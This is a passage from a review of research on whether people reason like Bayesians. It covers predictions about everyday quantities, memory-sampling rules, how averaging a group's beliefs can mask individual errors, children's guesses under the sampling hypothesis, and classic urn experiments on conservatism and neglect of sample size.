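Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply with the same main title, showed that individuals could know very little and still produce these medians. They simulated people who follow a simple rule:

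1. Recall two instances of the quantity, drawn at random from its true distribution.
2. Drop any instance smaller than the number in the question.
3. Report the smaller of those that remain.
4. If none remain, guess a fixed proportion above the number in the question.

Suppose someone can recall two poems, one of 5 lines and one of 12. Told that a friend's favourite line in a poem is line 2, this person predicts that the poem has 5 lines. If the favourite is line 8, the 5-line poem is too short, so the prediction is 12. If it is line 32, both are too short, so the person adds 30% to 32 and predicts about 42. Mozer and colleagues chose the 30% to fit the students' answers and used it for every quantity.

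A normalised error measured how far each model's predictions were from the students' medians. An error of 0 means a perfect fit, and an error of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average of the students' medians, whatever the starting number.

| Quantity | Bayesian model | Two-memory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cake baking times | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Representatives' terms | 0.20 | 0.16 |
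| Film earnings | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Film running times | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Poem lengths | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Waiting times | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Life spans | 0.26 | 1.25 |

The two-memory rule fitted better for six of the eight quantities, but the margin was wide only for cakes. Neither model fitted running times well by this measure, probably because the students' medians hardly changed, which left little variation to explain.

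The failure for life spans comes almost entirely from the question about a 96-year-old man. Most simulated people recalled no one who had lived longer, so they fell back on the guess and predicted that he would die at nearly 125. When Mozer and colleagues reduced the added proportion from 30% to 3%, the error fell to 0.19, below that of the Bayesian model. They justify the change by saying people know that hardly anyone lives to 125. But that is knowledge about the distribution of life spans, and the rule was supposed to show that people could predict without it.

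Mozer and colleagues say that, for pharaohs, the two models look equally good on a graph and the students' answers were least reliable where the Bayesian model did better. They also object that Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted the pharaoh prior to the students' answers, giving the Bayesian model an extra degree of freedom. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, however, report that they fixed the shape of the distribution in advance and took its scale from the 35 students who stated a typical reign, not from the predictions used to test the model.

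### Why so little knowledge is enough

The rule's success is less surprising given its arithmetic. In a power law with exponent γ, the chance that a randomly recalled instance exceeds x, given that it exceeds t, is (t/x)^(γ−1). If two recalled instances both exceed t, the chance that the smaller one also exceeds x is the square of this, (t/x)^(2γ−2). Under the Bayesian posterior, the chance of exceeding x is (t/x)^γ. The last two formulas are identical when γ is 2, so in that case reporting the smaller of the two instances is the same as drawing an answer at random from the posterior.

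For films, where γ is about 1.7, the match is only approximate. The Bayesian model's answer is $60 million. The median answer would be about $65 million among people who recall two films that earned more than $40 million and $106 million among those who recall only one, while those who recall none would say $52 million. The group's median can be close to the Bayesian answer even though many individual predictions are poor.

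Recalling more memories does not improve the rule. With many memories, the smallest one above t is only slightly above t, so the person predicts that everything is about to end. In the simulations, the rule with three memories again beat the Bayesian model on six of eight quantities, but with one memory it did worse than with two or three. Two is therefore the number that makes this rule work, which is weak evidence that people really recall two instances.

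### How much should people disagree?

If each person has only two memories to draw on, a group's answers should differ widely, so Mozer and colleagues also compared variability. They did not have the spread of the students' individual answers, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum had resampled those answers to estimate how much the group medians would vary if the experiment were repeated. Mozer and colleagues calculated the same thing for simulated groups and found that the students' medians varied at least as much. They concluded that the two-memory rule does not predict more disagreement than there was among the students.

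The comparison may be unfair to the Bayesian account, because Mozer and colleagues write that each student answered all five versions of a question, while Griffiths and Tenenbaum report that each answered only one. If the simulation used the full group of at least 126 people for every starting number, its medians would be about 2.2 times as stable as medians from a fifth as many people. The students' medians could then vary at least as much as the simulated ones even if individual students disagreed less than half as much as the rule predicts.

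High variability in students' answers would not identify the rule they use. Their answers would also vary if they held different priors, or if they reported a random value from the posterior instead of its median. Telling these explanations apart requires several answers from the same person.

### Twenty linked predictions per person

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, collected such answers from 35 people at universities in Australia and the United States. Each person made 20 predictions about each of eight quantities, in mixed order. The first question about each quantity used one of five starting numbers. After that, the computer picked each new number at random between zero and the person's previous answer about the same quantity. Someone who predicted that a 39-year-old man would live to 80 might next predict the life span of a man aged 23 or 71.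 Researchers call this procedure iterated learning, because each answer provides the data for the next question.

If a person answers by drawing at random from their Bayesian posterior, their answers should end up following their own prior. Suppose their latest answer, a predicted total, is a random draw from this prior. The computer then picks a random point t below that total, just as the model assumes people encounter events at a random point in life. Over many rounds, the totals that led to any given t will follow the posterior for that t. The person sees t and replaces the old total with a new draw from the same posterior. Since the old and new totals have the same distribution, the answers continue to follow the prior. Answers that start elsewhere move towards the prior as the influence of the first number fades.

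This argument assumes that people answer with random draws from the posterior, whereas in the 2006 model they report its median. The computer halves each answer on average before showing it again, and someone who always gave the median for film earnings would multiply the number shown by 1.5. Each answer would then average three-quarters of the one before, and the predictions would fall towards the earnings of the smallest films. An experiment that recovers the prior therefore supports a combined claim about what people know and how they turn it into an answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the two separately.

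Someone with two fixed memories should behave very differently. Suppose they remember one man who died at 70 and another who died at 84. Asked about a 39-year-old, they say 70. The next age they are asked about is at most 70, so they give the same answer to that question and to every later one. If the first question is about a 75-year-old, they say 84, but the next age has a five in six chance of being 70 or below, and once that happens they say 70 from then on. In simulations, between 94% and 100% of such people were giving a constant answer after ten questions, except for film earnings, where 77% were.

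Lewandowsky and colleagues left out marriages, whose lengths differ between the two countries, and waiting times, whose true distribution is unknown. For the other six quantities, they pooled the last ten answers from all 35 people and compared the resulting distribution with each model's predictions. The mean deviation was 11.1 for the Bayesian model and 30.1 for the two-memory rule. The rule did worse with five memories (39.5) and with ten (43.7).

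These averages combine millions of dollars with years, minutes and lines of verse, and film earnings dominate them. Without films, the deviations are 6.4 and 11.1, so the Bayesian model is still more accurate, but by a smaller margin. The two-memory rule did slightly better for poems and life spans. Pooling also has the original problem, because a combined distribution can match the records even if no single person's answers do.

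### What the individual answers show

To look at individuals, Lewandowsky and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's last ten answers about each quantity. The slope is how much the prediction rises when the number in the question rises by one. People with two fixed memories should have a slope of zero.

| Quantity | Deviation, Bayesian model | Deviation, two-memory rule | Mean individual slope | People with a slope of zero or less |
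|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film earnings | 34.6 | 125.2 | 0.86 | 1 of 35 |
| Poem lengths | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.65 | 3 of 35 |
| Life spans | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.22 | 9 of 35 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 3.3 | 16.9 | 0.82 | 3 of 35 |
| Film running times | 10.7 | 18.6 | 0.13 | 16 of 35 |
| Cake baking times | 7.0 | 10.9 | 0.22 | 5 of 35 |

The mean slope was significantly above zero for every quantity. For film earnings, poems, pharaohs and cakes, at least 30 of the 35 people had positive slopes. Life spans and running times are less informative, because the Bayesian curve for them is also nearly flat until the number approaches the mean. The positive slopes are strong evidence against two fixed memories, even for poems, where the pooled distribution had slightly favoured them. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the same people settled on quite different distributions for different quantities in the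 same session.

The slopes are much weaker evidence that individuals follow the Bayesian curves. For power-law quantities, Lewandowsky and colleagues put the Bayesian slope between 1 and 2. The mean slope for poems was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.49 to 0.81, lies entirely below that range. For film earnings the interval was 0.71 to 1.02, well below the slope of 1.5 in the 2006 model. The average line for films also started at $44 million, whereas a fixed-multiple rule starts at zero. Ten linked answers give only a rough estimate of a person's slope, and a few very large predictions can distort an average. Even so, people seem to have responded to the numbers less than the curves predict.

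People in the later experiment may also have overestimated pharaohs' reigns, even though the pooled answers deviated little. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the average individual line gives a total reign of about 25 years. The median prediction is 17.5 years with the historical prior and about 23 with the prior that the students stated in 2006.

Lewandowsky and colleagues plotted the Bayesian model against the answers of two participants but did not report how well it fitted each person. They explain that they could not fit the two-memory rule to individuals without guessing what each person remembered. Their title overstates what these tests show about individuals. The tests show that most people adjust their predictions to the number they see, in a way that two fixed memories cannot explain, but they do not show that a typical person's prior is accurate.

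The evidence that answers settled quickly is also weaker than it looks. Lewandowsky and colleagues counted a quantity as settled once people who started with different numbers no longer gave significantly different answers, which took between one and four questions. For pharaohs it took one question, but at that point some people had just read that a pharaoh had ruled for 1 year and others that he had ruled for 23. Under the Bayesian model, their predictions should have differed by 22 years. With about seven people per starting number, the test probably missed real differences.

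### Fresh memories each time

The experiment rules out the idea that people rely on the same two memories throughout. Someone who recalled two new instances for each question would give varying answers, so the prediction of a constant number would not apply. Mozer and colleagues' account allows for this version, since they write that people retrieve instances when asked a question, though they also describe people as knowing only a few. The deviation of 30.1 also applies only to fixed memories, because Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated it by assuming that everyone ends on a single number.

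Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that the experiment could not distinguish the full Bayesian model from one in which people have a large store of remembered instances but retrieve only a few for each question. In this second model, a person would discard the retrieved instances below t, the value given in the question. They would then weight each of the rest by 1/T, where T is its total, and pick one at random according to these weights. For example, if a film has taken $40 million so far and the person recalls films that earned $50 million, $80 million and $200 million, they would answer $50 million with a probability of 53%, $80 million with 33% and $200 million with 13%. With a large enough store, this procedure approximates a random draw from the posterior.

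Such a person knows a great deal about films but uses little of it in any one answer. This account keeps the simple process that Mozer and colleagues proposed but drops their assumption that people know little. It is a form of the sampling hypothesis, but reporting the smaller of two freshly retrieved memories is only sometimes equivalent to drawing from the posterior, and Lewandowsky and colleagues did not test that rule.

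### Buses, trains and an epidemic

Later work used linked predictions to investigate where accurate priors come from. The Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, an article by Lewandowsky, describes experiments in which Rachel Stephens and colleagues compared people in Australia and China. Both groups made good predictions about pharaohs. The Australians were fairly accurate about cake baking times but greatly overestimated the length of Beijing's bus routes. The Chinese participants, who were less familiar with baking, did better on buses than on cakes, but they still underestimated the length of bus routes in a system they knew. In two follow-up experiments, Australians made the same mistake about public transport in their own city.

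Familiarity therefore does not guarantee an accurate prior. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people predict well when they can retrieve a number directly. Most people know roughly how long humans live and how long modern monarchs have reigned, and can work from there to the pharaohs. Few passengers count the stops on their way home, so they must pick a value from a plausible range, which leaves more room for bias. The good results for pharaohs conflict with those of 2006, when students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years.

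Repeated predictions about a single event cause a different problem for the model. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, gives the example of a train passenger who says every minute that the trip will take 50 minutes in total. Under the 2006 model, a fixed prior would push this prediction up as the trip went on. For it to stay at 50, the passenger's prior has to shift towards shorter trips, slowly at first and then very fast. In Orr's illustration, the prior's median falls from 50 minutes to 32 between the 41st and the 49th minute. Nothing has happened to make short trips more plausible, so the model describes this passenger's sensible predictions poorly.

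Orr looked for the same pattern in 401 forecasts of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak, made by 39 users of the forecasting site Metaculus. They could revise their forecasts as often as they liked and had a link to daily case counts. Orr provisionally concludes that the model is incomplete because it cannot account for repeated judgments that depend on one another or for new information. A forecaster who sees cases level off knows more about the peak than one who knows only how many days ago the wave began. The 2006 questions avoided this difficulty by giving each student only a single number.

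## What a match between averages says about individuals

In the chart experiments and the predictions about everyday quantities, groups came closer to Bayes' rule than most of their members did. How much can be inferred about the members from this depends partly on how the researcher combines their answers, because different averages of the same beliefs can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Two people and three averages

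Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about an unknown proportion. Ann's prior is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 0.2, and Ben's is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.8. Both see 2 successes in 10 cases and follow Bayes' rule exactly, so Ann ends at Beta(4, 16), with a mean of 0.2, and Ben at Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 0.5. There are several ways to describe what the pair now believes:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
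|---|---|---|
| Average the Beta parameters, before or after updating | 0.350 | 0.10 |
| Let each person update, then average the two densities | 0.350 | 0.18 |
| Average the two prior densities, then apply Bayes' rule once | 0.205 | 0.10 |

The last method starts from a distribution with two humps, one for Ann's view and one for Ben's. A result of 2 in 10 had a probability of about 21% under Ann's prior and only 0.35% under Ben's. The result was therefore about 60 times as likely under Ann's prior, so her hump ends up with 98% of the weight.

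This method suits an outsider who thinks that either Ann or Ben is right and wants to find out which. It is a poor benchmark for how well they update. A researcher who compared their average answer of 0.35 with a "normative" 0.205 would conclude that the pair had badly underreacted to the data, even though neither made a mistake.

### Averages that commute with updating

Statisticians call a pooling rule "externally Bayesian" if it gives the same result whether the group pools its beliefs before or after updating. Weighted geometric averages have this property. To compute one, raise each member's density to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results and rescale, with weights that sum to one:

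g(θ) ∝ f₁(θ)^w₁ × f₂(θ)^w₂ × …

When the members update, Bayes' rule multiplies each density by the same likelihood L(θ). The product then gains a factor of L(θ)^(w₁ + w₂ + …), which equals L(θ) because the weights sum to 1. Updating the pooled prior once would add the same factor. In 1984 Christian Genest proved that, under mild technical conditions, this is the only rule that passes the test among those that compute the group's density at each value from the members' densities at that value and then rescale. Arithmetic averages of densities fail unless the members' weights also change according to how well each member predicted the data.

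A Beta density consists of powers of θ and 1 − θ, so taking a geometric average of Beta densities averages their exponents. Averaging everyone's α and β, as Kim and colleagues did, is therefore the same as taking an equally weighted geometric average of their densities. If all the participants had followed Bayes' rule, the aggregate posterior would have matched the normative one exactly, however much their priors differed.

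A mismatch in this average is therefore good evidence that at least some individuals departed from Bayes' rule, or that the elicitation distorted their beliefs. A match is much weaker evidence that individuals followed the rule, because their departures can cancel out in the average.

Averaging the parameters with equal weights also does not give people equal influence. If Ben's prior were Beta(80, 20), the correct posterior means would be 0.20 for Ann and 0.75 for Ben, which average 0.47. Averaging the parameters would give 0.66, because Ben's firm prior counts as many more imaginary cases than Ann's. A simple average of best guesses treats the two equally, but it is not externally Bayesian when some priors are firmer than others.

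### How a few confident people can make the average right

The same formulas show what it takes for the aggregate posterior to have the right spread. Let person i move from Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ) to Beta(αᵢ′, βᵢ′). Their implied sample size is the increase in the sum of the two parameters:

mᵢ = (αᵢ′ + βᵢ′) − (αᵢ + βᵢ)

The parameters of the aggregate posterior sum to the average prior sum plus the mean of the implied sample sizes, mᵢ, while those of the normative posterior sum to the average prior sum plus the true sample size, n. The variance of a Beta distribution depends only on its mean and the sum of its parameters. If the two posteriors have the same mean, their spreads are therefore equal exactly when the mean implied sample size equals n, whatever the median is.

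The published figures allow a rough check. Kim and colleagues report average priors equivalent to about 30 cases for the survey of women in tech and 71 for the one of assisted-living residents, but only for people who typed their answers. Across all elicitation methods, the mean implied sample sizes were 212 and 360.

| | Survey of 158 | Data on 750,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prior, in cases | 30 | 71 |
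| Prior plus mean implied sample size | 242 | 431 |
| Prior plus true sample size | 188 | 750,071 |
| Spread of aggregate posterior | about 12% too narrow | about 42 times too wide |

This reproduces the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. But someone who started from the average prior and reacted to the small survey as if it had 41 cases, the median implied sample size, would have a posterior about 60% too wide. A small minority can hide this in the average. If 380 of the 400 people who saw that survey reacted as if it had 41 cases and the other 20 as if it had about 2,400, the mean implied sample size would be very close to 158.

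Averaging can hide improvement too. In their third study, Kim and colleagues showed some people an animation of results that other samples of the same size might have produced. For the small survey, the median implied sample size was 97 without the animation and 166 with it, so the typical person who saw the animation came very close to the true 158. The mean barely differed, at 326 and 327. By the derivation above, the spread of the aggregate posterior would have been equally wrong in both cases. For the 750,000 residents, the animation raised the median from 216 to 734 and the mean from 810 to more than 60,000, which suggests that a few people had changed their answers enormously.

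Half of the people in this comparison had not stated a prior, so Kim and colleagues gave them the average prior from the earlier study. This makes the individual values less reliable, but it cannot by itself create such a large gap between the mean and median.

### Different minds behind the same average

The simplest explanation of a match is that everyone updates correctly and then makes random errors in reporting the result. Another is that people have opposite biases that cancel out in the average. For example, with the Beta(4, 16) prior and the survey in which 27 of 158 workers said yes, the normative posterior is Beta(31, 147). If half the group always reacts as if the survey had covered 40 people and the other half as if it had covered 276, all with the correct share of yes answers, their average parameters exactly match that posterior even though every individual is wrong. Asking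 them again would not help, because each person would repeat the same error.

A third explanation, the sampling hypothesis, is that a person's answer varies because it rests on a few random draws from the posterior. Unlike a general appeal to random error, this hypothesis predicts how much people should disagree. If someone reports a single draw from Beta(31, 147), their answer will typically differ from the posterior mean by about 0.028, the distribution's standard deviation. If everyone in a group shares this posterior and reports one draw, the distribution of their guesses will approximate it.

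By this standard, the errors in Kim and colleagues' first study were too large. About 95% of single draws from posteriors like this one would give errors between −0.06 and +0.06, but the actual errors ranged from −0.16 to +0.58. Sampling may have contributed to the variation, but most of it must have come from elsewhere.

The results for the large dataset are even harder to explain as draws from the correct posterior, which is so narrow that every draw would be nearly the same. Sampling could explain people's excess uncertainty only if they drew from distributions that were already much too wide, which would leave the main error unexplained.

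### Answering from one or a few draws

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest defence of the sampling hypothesis. It starts from cases in which the group looks Bayesian but individual answers do not. In one, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven test objects. The share of people who put each object in the first category almost perfectly matched a Bayesian model that averages over all possible sorting rules. But each person's seven answers looked as if they came from one or a few rules rather than from such an average, and more people seemed to use the more probable rules.

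Vul and colleagues also re-examined the students' predictions about cakes, films and pharaohs. Across seven quantities combined, the individual answers were spread out much like the Bayesian posterior, although the predictions for life spans were more tightly bunched. If all the students had reported the posterior median with small errors, their answers would have clustered around it. The result supports sampling, but differences between the students' priors could also explain it.

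A choice between two options shows what this way of answering costs. Suppose the posterior gives option A a probability of 0.7. Someone who uses the whole posterior always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. Someone who takes one draw and goes along with it chooses A 70% of the time. The chance of being right is then

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

In a large group of such people, 70% choose A, so the split of answers matches the posterior, but each person is right only 58% of the time.

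More draws help, but with quickly diminishing returns. A person who takes k draws and follows the majority is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), where q is the probability that the majority favours A. The last column below gives the average over problems of every difficulty, assuming all posterior probabilities are equally common.

| Draws | Chooses A when its probability is 0.7 | Is right in that case | Is right on average over all problems |
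|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 67% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 71% |
| Whole posterior | 100% | 70% | 75% |

On average, a single draw provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Vul and colleagues argue that further draws are often not worth the time. Suppose acting on a choice takes one second, each draw takes a tenth of a second, and every correct choice earns a dollar. In 100 seconds, a person who guesses at random makes 100 choices and earns about $50. With one draw per choice, the person has time for 91 choices and earns about $61. Three draws make each choice slightly more accurate but leave time for only 77 choices, which reduces earnings to $54.

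The best number of draws depends on how long each one takes and on the penalty for errors. If a draw takes as long as the action and errors carry no penalty, guessing at random earns more than taking any draws. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct choice, one draw is best as long as it takes more than about a tenth of the time needed to act. Vul and colleagues reach similar conclusions for choices among up to 32 options and for estimates of a continuous quantity, although dozens of draws can be worthwhile when each is quick and the target is demanding but achievable.

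Vul and colleagues predict that people take more draws when more is at stake. To test this, they used 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly chose between options with different chances of being correct. They estimated how many draws each choice reflected from how strongly people favoured the better option, and this number rose with the money at stake (r = 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). The correlation fits their theory, but they did not observe the draws, and people who pay more attention when the rewards are larger would also choose the better option more often.

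The argument is also less persuasive for the chart experiments, which asked people to report their uncertainty. One draw from the posterior is often enough to choose between two options, but it contains no information about the posterior's width. For a best guess, the loss is moderate. Averaging k draws gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1/k times the minimum, which is double the minimum for one draw and a third above it for three. Someone who has to describe a whole distribution needs many more draws, or some other way of knowing how uncertain to be.

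### Children guess the colour of a hidden block

In *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) tested the sampling hypothesis with four- and five-year-olds. An experimenter and a child counted coloured blocks into a container, and the experimenter poured them into an opaque bag. She then tipped the bag over as if by accident, and a toy lit up and played music. The child had to say what colour block had fallen into the toy and set it off.

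Children who always picked the likeliest colour would nearly all have given the same answer. Instead, their choices varied with the contents of the bag:

| Blocks | Probability of the likeliest colour | Guesses for that colour |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and 1 | 95% | 84% (21 of 25) |
| 20 and 5 | 80% | 70% (28 of 40) |
| 15 and 5 | 75% | 60% (15 of 25) |
| 18, 2 and 2 | 82% | 72% (36 of 50) |
| 14, 4 and 4 | 64% | 48% (24 of 50) |
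| Two bags, one picked at random | 65% | 68% (26 of 38) |
| The same blocks in a single bag | 64% | 67% (24 of 36) |

The experiment with two bags tested whether children were just repeating the proportions of colours they had seen. One bag held 14 red and 6 blue blocks, and the other held 2 blue blocks. Most of the blocks were red, but blue was the better guess because the experimenter would pick the all-blue bag half the time. The probability of blue was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. Most guesses were blue with two bags and red when all the blocks went into one bag, so the children were taking account of how the block had been selected.

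It is less clear that the children were sampling. In the first five rows of the table, they chose the most likely colour 10 to 16 percentage points less often than sampling predicts. Denison and colleagues explain the shortfall by assuming that some children guessed at random and the rest sampled. They compared this model with one in which the rest picked the most likely colour instead. The children's choices were about four times as probable under the sampling model in the two-colour experiments, and about seven times as probable in the three-colour experiment.

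These ratios favour sampling only moderately. Denison and colleagues acknowledge that children might aim for the most likely colour but make more mistakes when the numbers are closer together. This could also produce the gradual decline in the table. Most children in these comparisons guessed only once, so the percentages describe the group and cannot show whether any one child's answers would vary in the same proportions.

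The first experiment collected three guesses from each of 40 children, all with 20 red and 5 blue blocks. Half of the children answered all three questions in one session, and 16 of these 20 alternated between the colours, a pattern that independent draws would produce only about 16% of the time. These children may have taken the repeated question as a hint that their previous answer was wrong. The other 20 children waited a week between guesses. Ten of them said red every time, almost exactly as many as independent draws predict. But two said blue every time, which independent draws would produce in fewer than 1 in 100 children. The longer wait made the answers more independent, but not fully independent.

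### The same group result from a different process

A group's answers can match the posterior even when each person's answers depend on one another. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) proves this for a simple procedure. Each learner starts with one hypothesis drawn from the prior and keeps it as long as it fits the evidence. When the evidence contradicts it, the learner draws a new one from the updated posterior.

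Suppose 50% of a group initially believe hypothesis A, 30% believe B and 20% believe C, in line with the prior. New evidence rules out C but fits A and B equally well. Supporters of A and B keep their views, while C's supporters switch to A or B in a ratio of 5 to 3, which adds 12.5 percentage points to A and 7.5 to B. The group is now split 62.5% to 37.5%, exactly as Bayes' rule requires, although only 20% of its members changed their minds. If everyone had drawn a new hypothesis at random from the updated probabilities, the split would have been the same, but many more people would have changed their minds.

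Bonawitz and colleagues looked for this difference in an experiment with children and adults. Participants predicted how red and yellow blocks would light each other up, and their predictions indicated which of 16 possible rules they had in mind. They then saw one demonstration and predicted again. The share of people who favored each rule after the demonstration correlated strongly with the rule's Bayesian posterior probability (r = 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults). The researchers estimated the prior from the groups' first answers.

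Among people whose first rule was consistent with the demonstration, only 2 of 15 children and 3 of 20 adults switched to another. If everyone had drawn a new rule independently, about 42% of these children and 62% of these adults would have been expected to switch. In another experiment, where the evidence made some answers more probable without ruling any out, adults again tended to keep their earlier answers, while independent draws described the children's answers better. In both experiments, the groups' answers followed the posterior reasonably well, so the group results could not show whether people were keeping their earlier answers or drawing new ones independently.

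In this procedure a learner holds only one hypothesis at a time. A group's choices can therefore match the posterior in detail even if no individual has any sense of how uncertain their own answer is. The uncertainty shows up as disagreement between people. This is probably the most serious limitation of such a match for a researcher who wants to know whether individuals understand uncertainty.

### Is a matching group evidence for Bayesian individuals?

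The philosophers Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argue that researchers have been counting the wrong result as support. Suppose the evidence gives three hypotheses posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If everyone has this posterior and wants to be right, everyone should choose the third hypothesis. Yet many studies treat it as a success for the Bayesian model when 30%, 30% and 40% of participants choose the three hypotheses. Eberhardt and Danks point out that four claims behind such studies cannot all be true:

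- People update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- They choose the option with the highest expected value, given their beliefs.
- The experiment gives everyone the same prior and the same reasons to prefer one answer to another.
- The split of answers in the group matches the posterior that each person should have.

A defender of the Bayesian model could give up the second claim and say that each person chooses at random, in proportion to the posterior probabilities. Eberhardt and Danks reply that this makes people rational learners but irrational decision makers, who accept a success rate of 58% when they could get 70%. They also find it odd that people could do difficult Bayesian calculations but fail at the simple final step of picking the option with the highest probability.

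The sampling hypothesis has a good answer to the second point. Someone who draws from a posterior never has a list of probabilities, so picking the largest is not a simple final step. Taking few draws also saves time, which could justify the lower success rate. But people have little reason to hurry in an experiment with one question and no time limit, so Vul and colleagues' account works best if people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory.

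Eberhardt and Danks raise a similar problem for a defence based on competition. If food is at one site with a probability of 75% and at another with 25%, animals competing for it can do well by dividing themselves between the sites in that ratio. But finding a true hypothesis does not use it up, so it is unclear why people trying to identify one would behave like competing foragers.

Alternatively, the defender could give up the third claim. Perhaps people bring different priors to the experiment and each chooses the hypothesis they consider most probable. This would explain why they disagree, but it would not normally make the split of answers follow Bayes' rule. Suppose 70 of 100 people give hypothesis A a prior probability of 60% and the other 30 give it 40%, with B as the only alternative. They then see evidence that is twice as probable under B. Everyone now considers B more likely,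 so support for A falls from 70% to zero, whereas applying Bayes' rule to the original 70% gives 54%. Eberhardt and Danks show that the split follows Bayes' rule only for special combinations of priors and evidence, so a match would be largely accidental.

Their argument applies most directly to experiments in which each person makes one choice. Kim and colleagues measured each person's prior and asked for a distribution, so their comparison does not depend on the third claim and can reveal individual errors, though it does not show what produced them. Eberhardt and Danks also distinguish between a group whose answers match a posterior and a person who draws answers from their own posterior. If people share a posterior, drawing answers from it would produce the group match, but confirming that a person does this requires repeated answers from them in the same situation.

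Other critics of Bayesian models focus on the benchmark. In the model of everyday predictions, people are assumed to come across an event at a random point. This is unrealistic for films, because successful ones earn much of their money at the start. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million of its eventual $533 million in its first three days, so nobody would have heard that it had made only $10 million. A model that allowed for this would predict lower totals, and the students' answers would look too high instead of optimal. The assumption is also unrealistic for poems, since people mostly choose the first or last line as their favourite.

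The choice of tasks also matters. People judge fairly accurately whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many make systematic mistakes about which way a balance beam will tip, even though the same physical principles apply. A researcher who studied only towers could conclude that people reason almost optimally about physics.

The sampling hypothesis adds another free choice, the number of draws. When the posterior favours A with a probability of 0.7, a group in which 70% choose A fits one draw per person, 84% fits five draws per person, and 100% fits everyone using the whole posterior. If researchers choose the number after seeing the answers, almost any majority above 70% will look Bayesian. Vul and colleagues' analysis limits this freedom by predicting how the number should change with the stakes and the time available. To test that prediction, researchers would have to estimate in advance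 how much time or effort a draw takes, then check whether the same people choose differently when that amount changes.

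## Laboratory tasks with known odds and varying sample sizes

In urn experiments, researchers tell participants the prior and explain where the data come from, so Bayes' rule gives the same posterior for everyone and researchers do not have to elicit participants' prior beliefs.

In a typical version, bag A contains 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and bag B contains 40 red and 60 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random, draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next, and asks how likely they are to have come from bag A. A red ball is 1.5 times as probable from bag A as from bag B, so each red ball multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. After 8 red balls and 4 blue ones, there are 4 more red than blue, so the odds on A are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%.

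Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends only on how many more red balls than non-red balls the sample contains. Four red balls out of 4, 8 out of 12 and 52 out of 100 are therefore equally strong evidence for bag A, although the last sample looks almost balanced.

### Weights on the prior and the data

Researchers usually analyse the answers with a regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the regression estimates a weight for each part:

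ln(posterior odds) = δ × ln(prior odds) + γ × ln(likelihood ratio)

Both weights are 1 for a Bayesian. As with the weights on Beta parameters, a γ below 1 means underinference and a δ below 1 means base-rate neglect. Suppose bag A has a prior probability of one third, and the sample again has 8 red balls and 4 blue ones:

| Weight on the prior, δ | Weight on the data, γ | Probability of bag A |
|---|---|---|
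| 1 | 1 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 61% |

Researchers cannot work out both weights from one answer. Someone who says 61% might have given the prior and the data a weight of 0.5 each, or might have used the prior correctly and given the data a weight of 0.71. Researchers therefore vary the prior and the sample, or make the two bags equally likely, so that the log prior odds are zero and δ has no effect. Any error must then come from how the person used the data.

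The regression also assumes that a person's γ is the same for every sample, although urn experiments have shown since the 1960s that it varies.

### From conservatism to the neglect of sample size

The psychologist Ward Edwards described the classic result in 1968. One bag has 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and the other has the reverse. A sample of 12 chips from one of the bags contains 8 red ones. Most people put the probability that it came from the mainly red bag between 70% and 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. Their answers correspond to a γ of about 0.25 to 0.41. Edwards estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should.

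In experiments that Lawrence Phillips and Edwards published in 1966, participants revised their answers as chips appeared one at a time. How much they underinferred did not depend on the prior or on how many chips they had seen, but they underinferred less when each chip was less informative.

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky presented whole samples at once in 1992. They told participants that a coin favoured either heads or tails by 3 to 2, and gave them results from 3 to 33 spins. In four of these samples, heads outnumbered tails by three, so the correct probability that the coin favoured heads was always 77%. The median answers fell steadily as the samples grew:

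| Result | Share of heads | Correct answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 100% | 77% | about 85% |
| 4 heads in 5 spins | 80% | 77% | about 80% |
| 6 heads in 9 spins | 67% | 77% | about 67% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 59% | 77% | about 60% |

Griffin and Tversky concluded that people attend mainly to how lopsided a sample is and adjust too little for its size. In their analysis, lopsidedness affected confidence almost three times as strongly as sample size did, whereas Bayes' rule gives them equal influence.

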